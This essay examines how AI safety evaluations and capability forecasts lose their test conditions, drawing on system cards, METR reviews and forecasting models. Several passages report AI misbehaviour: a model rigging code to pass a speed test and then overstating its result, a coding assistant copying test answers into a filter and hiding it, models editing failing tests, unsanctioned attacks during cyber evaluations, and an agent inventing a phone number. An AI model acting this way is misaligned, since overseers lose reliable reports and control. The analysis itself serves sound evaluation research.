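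The incidents also don't separate ability from conduct. A model may have been able to enter these systems for months before it did, and then done so only because it became more willing or its testers made a mistake. AISI examined willingness separately in its simulations. It told GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation, then used other AI models to simulate everything it encountered, including the systems it was not supposed to touch. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Because no real system was involved, an attack that appeared to succeed in this test is no evidence that it would have worked. Zero Energy measures the model's ability instead.

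Criminals' use of AI also provides evidence about real targets, but it is equally incomplete. In late September, Martin reported that software makers had issued updates at record rates since June, but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless warned that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow, because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. The number of attacks depends on both how many criminals use the models and what the models can do, so the lack of a comparable rise by September was weak evidence that the models could not break into real companies.

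## How test conditions drop out of published safety claims

Evaluators usually describe a test's conditions somewhere, but people who repeat the result may leave them out. Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 are a well-documented example. The company used the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, both to advertise the model and to argue that it was too weak to be dangerous.

### One result from the test to the debate

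The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card*, Anthropic's description of the model and its tests, includes tests of whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic reasoned that a model could not do this if it was unable to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. The company took the 42 usable SWE-bench Verified tasks estimated to take more than one hour, gave the model each bug report and "relevant code context", and graded the patches with automated tests. To cross the threshold, the model had to solve more than half of the tasks on average. It solved an average of 9.65, or 23%.

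In its table of tests, Anthropic described this one as testing whether models can "resolve real-world GitHub issues like a software engineer". That description omits the supplied code and the automated grading. In its summary of the results, Anthropic compared the 23% with "our 50% threshold for 2-8 hour software engineering tasks". The tasks only had to take more than one hour, and the screeners had estimated that just three tasks in the whole benchmark would take more than four, but a reader of the summary would assume that the tasks took two to eight hours. The overview at the start of the chapter gives only the decision, based on this and many other tests, that the model needs the safeguards of Anthropic's second safety level and not the stricter third.

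Anthropic's launch page, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, charts the model's record score on SWE-bench Verified, which the caption describes as a test of the "ability to solve real-world software issues". The chart covers the whole benchmark, where about nine in ten tasks take under an hour, and the details of the set-up are in an appendix rather than the caption.

*Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, one of the first outside reports, restored a test condition that had been dropped. The forum post, written about an hour and a half after the launch, explained that besides an ordinary single-attempt score, Anthropic had published one for which the model wrote many patches, discarded those that failed the visible tests and submitted the best of the rest. The safety test averaged single attempts, so comparing its score with the best advertised one would mean comparing different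 numbers of attempts as well as different tasks.

By mid-2025 the result had become part of an argument about whether companies' safety claims deserve trust. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety practices, wrote that Anthropic claimed to have shown the model can't do software tasks that take two to eight hours. But Anthropic's evidence was only that the model solved fewer than half of a set of somewhat shorter tasks. A 23% success rate doesn't show that a model can't do the tasks, particularly when a user can try again.

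### Whether the missing conditions mattered

The mislabelled task length did not weaken Anthropic's argument. A model that fails most tasks of one to four hours is unlikely to do better on tasks of two to eight hours, so failure on the shorter tasks is stronger evidence of limited ability.

Unfair tests are a more serious worry, because they can make a capable model look weak. OpenAI's auditors later found serious flaws in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 could not solve consistently. If the same share of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures, about 19 out of 32, came from flawed tasks, it would have solved 9.65 of the remaining 23, or 42%, which is much closer to the threshold but still below it. This estimate is probably too generous, because a weaker model than o3 also fails more of the fair tasks.

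METR's 59-minute time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet independently supports Anthropic's conclusion. METR's curve implies a success rate of about 33% on two-hour tasks and 11% on eight-hour tasks. Anthropic was therefore probably right that the model could not reliably do such work, but a reader of the summary could not have known how good the evidence was.

Another of Anthropic's tests was less conclusive than its summary suggested. The model had to remove near-duplicates from a file, and Anthropic would rule out the capability if fewer than 20% of trials reached a set score. Four of the 30 trials (13%) did, which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it. With only 30 trials, the true rate could be from about 4% to 31%, so the test could not establish whether it was below the threshold.

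### Strong scores and unexplained conclusions

In June 2025 Stein-Perlman published a broader critique of the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models weren't too dangerous to release. The models often did well on the tests, but the companies still concluded that the models were safe. They mostly did not explain how they reached that conclusion from the results, or what result would have changed it.

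Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies got less out of their models than a determined user would. On part of RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.24 and its predecessor at 0.21, where 1 is an expert's solution. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for that predecessor on the same tasks. Changing the evaluator apparently made ten times as much difference as changing the model. Anthropic had warned in the card that infrastructure differences prevented a direct comparison with METR's scores, but did not say how much of the gap they explained.

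The number of attempts can matter as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. Anthropic had planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that a developer could easily improve such a model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it instead used the average of single attempts. An average is a natural way to measure reliability, but a safety test is also meant to warn of what the model could soon do.

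Stein-Perlman's main example was biology. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* said that the models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but had not reached the "High" level in the company's safety framework. It reported four biology tests and noted that the first, on long written questions, was nearing saturation. Stein-Perlman wrote that the models matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three, and that this seemed to be evidence that o3 was dangerous, or at least no evidence that it wasn't.

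The system card gives a more mixed picture. The models were o3 and the smaller o4-mini, in several versions.

| Test | Answer format | Expert scores | Result for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | One choice from a list | 40% (average) | Above the average, as was the much older GPT-4o |
| Repairing faulty laboratory procedures | Written answer | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | All below the consensus, and all but one version below the median |
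| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Above 63% but below 80% |

Only one of these three tests required written answers, and the models mostly did worse than the experts on it. OpenAI made this test by removing the options from published multiple-choice questions, and called the new version harder and more realistic. Critics, like companies, can leave out test conditions. Stein-Perlman's summary omitted the answer format, which made the warning sound stronger than it was.

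The answer format also affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both used SecureBio's virology questions, but OpenAI asked for a single choice while Anthropic kept the all-or-nothing format. Experts averaged 40% on the single-choice version and about 22% on the all-or-nothing version, so "above the human baseline" refers to a different score in each company's system card.

Stein-Perlman's central complaint about o3 still holds after these corrections. OpenAI reported the scores and its safety group's decision, but did not say which scores would have put o3 at the High level. For cybersecurity, it said that neither model could "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level exercises. o3 had solved 59% of them with 12 attempts at each, and OpenAI also did not say what percentage would be sufficient.

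The complaint applies less to Anthropic's card. Anthropic stated a 50% threshold for the coding tasks and required expert-level results in every specialty on the virology test. It also ran a trial in which people wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model's help. One group averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic had set the acceptable limit at 2.8 times the unaided score, or 67%, which a participant could reach. It withheld some weapons thresholds and results because it considered them sensitive, but it shared the full assessment with its outside testers.

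The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found no clear benefit for novices, which gave OpenAI's conclusion some support. But the trial came too late to supply what the argument lacked in April 2025.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter defended high thresholds. The commenter argued that a model could score very well on existing tests and still be of little practical use, because those tests don't require it to remember things over a long project or learn as it goes. That is a reasonable argument for setting a threshold well above the human average, but a company that relies on it should say so and name the further test that would settle the matter.

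### Advertising a capability and dismissing a warning

Anyone who cites an easier variant can emphasize how it resembles the target task or how it differs. On the launch page for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic described SWE-bench Verified as a test of real-world software work. In the model's system card, it noted that the model was starting to match or exceed people on biology tests, but cautioned that such results may not translate into real-world ability. Both statements are defensible, since the benchmark uses real bugs and laboratory experience does matter. But a company can justify any conclusion it likes if it stresses the similarity when a high score helps sales and the difference when a high score is worrying.

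Probability theory limits how far an honest evaluator can go in this direction. Let D be the claim that a model is dangerous. Before the test,

P(D) = P(low score) × P(D | low score) + P(high score) × P(D | high score).

Suppose that an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and a 60% chance that it will get a low score, and would lower the estimate to 2% if it did. Then

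0.10 = 0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × P(D | high score),

and the estimate after a high score has to be 22%. An evaluator who takes comfort from a low score must be prepared to worry more after a high one. The increase may be small if a high score was likely all along, but it can't be zero. Companies that write down both estimates before the test would find it much harder to explain away the result.

Outsiders also have usually chosen their conclusion first when they cite the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy result as proof that AI can break into any company, or dismiss it because the network had no defenders.

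### From inability to safeguards

Companies have since moved away from arguing that their best models are incapable of serious harm. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, released later in 2025, as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards, although its system card reported no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. About three months after the June critique, Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all now said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. More recently, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the protections it had built for Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". CB-1 is Anthropic's label for a level of chemical and biological risk.

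As with OpenAI's precautions for Astra, these companies acted without having to prove the danger was real. But their safety claims then depend on whether the safeguards work, and tests of safeguards have conditions too. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters were robust, while Google DeepMind had released almost no information about its own. Even robust filters work only when they are running. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed in the report that one of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, had a gap in coverage that the company failed to notice for eleven months.

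Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still argues from inability. Its case on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) opens with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed.

METR reviewed that part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker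 than the public evidence suggested.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was limited because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A more awkward problem is that the review relied on limits to the models' abilities, which evaluators are becoming less able to measure. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in the report, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities, but could not find one. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based on past trends, the model's mistakes in a more open-ended task, and a little information from Anthropic.

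METR reached similar conclusions about the risk that AI will automate research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the previous report from February 2026, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

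METR had much better access for the November work but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is real, but the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusions and only part of the basis for them. METR partly made up for this by listing the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

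Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record that October in a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, not to METR. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply. Amodei wrote that Anthropic maintains very strong biological safeguards, at a high commercial cost, because it has seen concerning results in uplift trials and has blocked possible attempts at misuse. The cost is some evidence that Anthropic believes its own warnings, but outsiders can't judge from it how well the safeguards work.

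Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the obstacle is more basic: companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, so it is too early to talk of auditing them. The o3 card is a small example. It omits the threshold, so an auditor could have confirmed every score in it and still been unable to check the conclusion.

### Publishing the conditions with the score

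The easiest remedy is to publish more details. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, recommends that companies disclose how they built and graded each test, how they prompted the model, how human experts performed and how the results support the conclusion. NIST's guidance on benchmark evaluations covers similar details for automated tests in general.

OpenAI's o3 card already contains many of these details, including answer formats and expert scores. A reporting standard would have helped most by requiring OpenAI to explain how it got from the scores to its decision. In Anthropic's case, it might have prevented "more than one hour" from becoming "2-8 hour". Companies already have this information, so reporting it would mainly take some writing time and risk telling a would-be attacker something useful. A company can limit that risk by giving the sensitive parts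 to outside reviewers, as Anthropic did, and by stating publicly what it left out.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recorded each benchmark score with the test's version and conditions. For attacks on a model's safeguards, they also recorded the number of attempts and who or what judged success. If a paper didn't give these details, they kept only a narrower claim without the number. Readers, including journalists and policymakers, could adopt this rule with almost no effort.

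Disclosure can't correct a badly run test, though. Even if Anthropic had reported its RE-Bench result in full, the score would still have been 0.21 for a model that scored 0.51 in METR's test.

### Reading the logs

Most tests of AI agents produce a pass or a fail, but the software also logs what the agent read, did and wrote in its reasoning. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that evaluators must study these logs to know what a score means. In some of the cases they list, logs showed that agents had looked up the answers. In others, logs showed that a fault in the test had hindered the agent. One scoring bug lowered METR's result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

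They also examined the logs of a simulated airline service desk, where an agent handles customers' requests. The strictest score counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led evaluators to underestimate the best agents on this measure by nearly half. They also found mistakes in the logs that were not visible in the scores and would probably cause serious failures in real use.

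The Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card includes a log in which Anthropic asked the model to speed up a training program that took about 20 seconds per step. The model made it seven times faster, compared with four times for a human expert, and every test passed. It then kept making changes, broke some of the calculations, and wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected numbers. The final version took about 82 seconds per step, but the model still reported that it was much faster. A grader who looked only at the tests would have recorded a success, and one who looked only at the final speed would have missed that an earlier version had beaten the expert.

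Kirgis and colleagues say that log analysis costs far less than running more tests. That is true of a few hundred logs, but a thorough search can involve hundreds of millions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its models had reached the internet during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three break-ins at real organisations but missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other cases as serious. Searching transcripts was the only way to discover that the actual test conditions differed from the intended ones, but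 the result depends on how well Claude reviews the work of other Claude models.

### Testing in the open

A more expensive remedy is to replace the easier variant with a real task. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *open-world evaluation* for a test with one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, and the evaluators study the logs in detail instead of calculating an average score.

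For their first such test, they had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It had to sign the app, write a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through Apple's review. The agent succeeded but needed one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for the reviewers. The test cost about $1,000. Writing the app accounted for $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a larger project in which its agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run.

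Anthropic could have given Claude 3.7 Sonnet several half-day jobs from its own engineers, with the usual vague instructions, and asked those engineers whether they would use the results. This would have been a far better check on the model than 42 bug fixes with supplied context. It would also have exposed the problem METR later found, that maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of open-world evaluations. Other researchers can't repeat one exactly, judging the result takes an expert's time, and an intervention that helps the agent can obscure how much it did itself. The biggest problem for safety claims is the small number of attempts. One success proves that the task is possible, but it could come from an agent that succeeds only one time in twenty. One failure is even weaker evidence, since an agent that usually succeeds might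 have failed that once. Open-world evaluations are therefore much more useful for early warning than for ruling out a capability. They also can't be used for the most dangerous tasks, which nobody can responsibly let an agent attempt for real.

### When an AI assistant changes the test

These remedies depend on the evaluator knowing what the test contains, which may be less certain when an AI assistant helps to build it. The evidence is anecdotal. One developer had a spam filter, based on a language model, that classified about 75% of test messages correctly, and asked a coding assistant to add new examples to the filter's instructions. The assistant copied in test messages that the filter had misclassified. The filter's score rose because its instructions now contained the answers. When the developer objected, the assistant did it again in a way that was harder to notice.

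The developer then recreated the situation 20 times with each of four models. Qwen3-coder copied test messages in 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The model mentioned the copying in only two of those 26 runs. This was a small, self-funded experiment on a single task, and two of the four models were from early or mid-2025, so it doesn't show how often this happens in serious evaluations.

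The evidence that models tamper with tests during ordinary programming is firmer. Anthropic reported in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card that the model sometimes edited a failing test to match its own code, usually after several legitimate attempts had failed. Anthropic reduced this behaviour before release but did not eliminate it. The developer of the spam filter suggests scoring each task twice, once as a busy user would and once after checking for copied or altered tests. The difference between the scores would show how much of an apparent improvement came from making the test easier.

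## What easier variants do to forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Governments want to know when a future model will be able to do something dangerous, because laws and safeguards take time to prepare. Forecasters usually estimate this by extending a trend in test scores, and most of those scores come from easier task variants. A forecaster who ignores this can predict a date that is too early or too late.

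### From a trend to a date

A typical forecaster fits a trend to past scores, picks a threshold score, and works out when the trend will reach it. The forecaster substitutes the easier variant for the target task when picking the threshold, by assuming that a model with that score can do the target task.

METR's time horizon suits this method because the threshold can be set by how long a task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the larger set of tasks that METR adopted in January 2026, the doubling time is about six and a half months for the whole period, but only a little over four months since 2023.

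METR has used this trend in safety judgments. It had concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from rogue replication (a model copying itself and running outside human control). When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, which was in line with the trend. METR also considered hand-scored tasks and other benchmarks, and judged the model a low-risk improvement. An easier variant is fairly safe for this purpose because it overstates the model's ability, which makes the model look closer to dangerous capabilities than it is.

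Predicting when a danger will arrive is harder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". It was written for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. A superhuman coder does the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer. The danger is that such a system could speed up AI development beyond anyone's control.

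One of their two methods extends the time horizon. They started from the 15-minute tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80% of the time, and assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's median threshold was ten years of human work, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. If the doubling time stays constant and a working year has 2,000 hours, the trend reaches the shorter threshold after about 45 months and the longer one after 73. (Both forecasters still got a median of 2027 from this method, because they also allowed for progress to speed up.)

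The forecast's ten-year threshold includes a correction for the easier variant. The threshold is about six months for real work timed against the best engineers, but ten years for tasks like METR's, timed by METR's method. This is a correction by a factor of 20, and few forecasters state the size of theirs.

### How much a gap delays the forecast

Suppose that the measured horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D months, and that the real horizon is always the measured one divided by g. The measured horizon reaches a threshold T after

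D × log₂(T / H₀) months.

The real horizon must grow g times as much, so it takes D × log₂(gT / H₀) months. Subtracting one from the other gives

delay = D × log₂(g).

METR (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about 50 minutes when automated tests judged its patches and 8 minutes when maintainers did. If the maintainers' standard is the real one, g is 50/8 = 6.25, and log₂(g) is about 2.6 doublings. Models would then reach a given threshold by the maintainers' standard about 19 months after they reach it on the tests if horizons double every seven months, or about 11 months after if they double every four. These figures illustrate the method and aren't a forecast, because both horizons are rough and their ratio may change.

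Because the formula uses a logarithm, even a large gap causes only a moderate delay. Doubling the factor by which the tests overstate the horizon adds only one doubling time to the delay. Lifland and Jurkovic's factor of 20 gives a delay of about 19 months at their doubling time.

The delay is no longer constant if the real horizon grows more slowly than the measured one. The table starts from 50 and 8 minutes and assumes that the measured horizon doubles every four months. These numbers are also illustrative.

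| Threshold | Months until the measured horizon reaches it | Further delay if the real horizon also doubles every 4 months | Further delay if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 13 | 11 | 22 |
| One working month | 31 | 11 | 31 |
| One working year | 45 | 11 | 38 |

We don't know which column is more accurate, because METR's comparison was too noisy to show whether the real horizon grows more slowly.

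Growth could also accelerate. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take at most 45 months (4.5 / 0.1), however distant the threshold. In that version, the factor of 20 between real work and METR's tasks delays the result by only about five months. The gap therefore matters much less to a forecast that assumes accelerating progress than to one that assumes steady growth.

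### How a small gain can hide a large one

An easier variant can also make a forecaster miss a fast-approaching danger. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has an independent probability p of succeeding at each. Its chance of completing the attack is p¹⁰.

| Success at each step | Success at all ten |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

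A benchmark that tests the steps separately would show a rise from 90% to 95%, which looks like slow progress near the top of the scale. But the same improvement would raise the chance of completing the attack from about one in three to three in five.

This is also an illustration, and real steps are not independent. If nearly all of a model's failures come from one hard step, improving at the other nine barely raises its chance of completing the attack. Retries can raise that chance a lot even if the model's single-attempt score stays the same. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time, notices every failure and gets one equally good second try would pass each step 99% of the time and could complete the attack about 90% of the time.

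The effect is stronger in longer chains. Taking over the AI Security Institute's simulated network requires 32 steps. One version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and another in 6 of 10. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, those rates would correspond to 96.3% and 98.4% success at each step, a difference of about two points, which few evaluators would find alarming on a quiz.

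This problem affects METR's time horizons less because METR scores whole tasks. It matters most for tests that cover one part of a job at a time, such as written biology questions.

### What saturation does to a trend

Scores have a ceiling, so their trend flattens even if the models keep improving at the same rate. Suppose a model's odds of answering a question correctly double every year. A score of 2% would rise to about 4%, a score of 50% to 67%, and a score of 94% to 97%. Someone who reads the raw scores would see little progress, then a sudden jump, then a plateau. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, admits he made this mistake in early 2025 because he didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

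A time horizon has no such ceiling as long as the evaluator has tasks that the models fail. METR was running out of them when it measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 hours to more than 60. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom. At a four-month doubling time, that equals 14 months of progress, which is longer than the 11-month delay from the difference between tests and maintainers.

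METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that even the larger set of tasks from January was already nearly saturated. The usual remedy is to add harder tasks, but new tasks can change the trend as well as extend it. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the original tasks and 131 days with the new set. A forecaster who switched to the new set would have moved the predicted date for a threshold ten doublings away about 11 months earlier, without learning anything about a new model.

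In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. METR estimated how long the tasks added in November would take a person, so the trend now depends more on judgment than it did when most tasks took a few hours.

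Saturation makes it especially hard to rule out a danger. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10%. Cotra still thought full automation was much more likely to take three to five years, but no longer saw a solid trend showing that it wouldn't happen soon.

Cotra also questions whether time horizons mean much beyond a few weeks. Debugging one failing test is hard to split among several people, but a team can divide a year-long software project into pieces that take a week or two. If agents could do the same, a model that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. The threshold for dangerous work would then be much closer than ten years. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a project so cleanly is itself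 a long, difficult task.

### What forecasters got wrong

In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. The longest measured at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra went higher in case progress had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Cotra raised the prediction to more than 100 hours. If The Information's figure is right, Astra was at about 40 hours in November, so the first prediction was too low and the second was probably too high.

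*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were the only group that mostly overestimated it, but only slightly.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
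| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

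Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters but was still far off on the first two. One reason is that Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts therefore often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

Todd also overestimated the gap between tests and real work. FrontierMath's problems have known answers, and Todd expected original mathematics to be much harder for AI, as did most researchers. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Yet by October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. A forecaster who had heavily discounted mathematics scores because the test was an easier variant would have done worse than one who had taken them at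 face value.

Forecasters have also expected too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing good arguments that the time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which still makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may also prove too high.

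Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast scores would rise, but they overestimated what such scores would mean in practice for people using AI in a laboratory. Their median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the trial's core workflow, but only 5.2% did. There is far more evidence of the underestimation, since the overestimate comes from a single trial of 2025 models.

### When the two errors cancel

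A forecaster who overestimates AI's current time horizon and underestimates how fast it grows can get nearly the right date by accident. Suppose the measured horizon is 50 minutes, the real horizon is 8 minutes, and both double every four months. A forecaster who mistakes the measured horizon for the real one and believes it doubles every seven months would predict that AI will handle eight-hour tasks in 23 months, when the correct answer is 24.

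This works only for thresholds close to eight or ten hours. The forecaster predicts 54 months for tasks that take a working month, when the correct answer is 41, and 79 months for tasks that take a working year, when the correct answer is 55. The forecast error from the wrong growth rate increases with every doubling, whereas a constant gap delays every threshold by the same 11 months. The forecast is therefore much too late for distant thresholds, which tend to be the most dangerous.

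Correcting only one error can make the forecast worse. If the forecaster learned the true doubling time but still trusted the score, the forecast for eight-hour tasks would change from 23 months to 13, which is 11 months too early. People who raised their expectations after each new record in 2026 without asking how the evaluators had graded it may well have made this mistake.

A date that is right by accident is also a poor basis for policy if a safeguard depends on the score. For example, o3 matched a top team of virologists on a written test at least five years before most surveyed experts had expected. A government that had planned to act when a model reached that score would have been unprepared. If no harm followed, officials might decide that the test was meaningless and ignore the next warning.

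### Adding up the gaps

In their other method, "benchmarks and gaps", Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the difference between the test and the target task separately. They begin with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, where people typically score 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. They use five of the seven tasks, having dropped one because a model could do well by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They count the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, and a curve fitted to past records reached that score in 2026.

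They then list what an AI that aces RE-Bench would still lack. They define each gap by a milestone harder than the last, so an AI has to pass the milestones in order. They estimate how many months each would take at the 2024 pace of progress. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table shows the medians in months.

| What the AI must also be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
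|---|---|---|---|
| Complete projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in code bases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Do the specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Work cheaply and quickly enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

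The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. These sums are too low as estimates of the total, because the ranges stretch much further above the medians than below them. For example, Lifland's estimate for working without supplied tests has an 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of 6 months but an average of about 21.

That row is also the closest to the paired comparisons in coding. To estimate it, Lifland and Jurkovic looked at how much RE-Bench scores fell without *best-of-K sampling*, in which the model makes several attempts and submits the one that scores highest. A model can do this only if it can check its score as it works. They converted this difference between an easier and a harder condition into months of progress. Even with this measurement, the forecasters' estimates ranged from 3 to 18 months.

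Writing down the gaps makes it easy to see where forecasters disagree, and to correct one number without starting again. However, people are bad at listing in advance what a job requires, and new obstacles tend to appear once AI has overcome the known ones. The "anything else" row is an attempt to allow for such obstacles, but nobody has data for it.

The method is also complicated enough that mistakes can go unnoticed. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model in response to criticism, and its median for the superhuman coder moved from 2028 to 2030. In December Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed that a programming error had exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development before that point, which had shifted the date by about nine months. Lifland's overall forecast had been 2030 from the start, partly to allow for unknown flaws in the model, so in this case a rough personal adjustment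 was about as useful as the detailed calculation.

### Measuring the speed-up directly

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced both methods in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model's first version relied on METR's time horizons. The group later listed the weaknesses of this approach. One was that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

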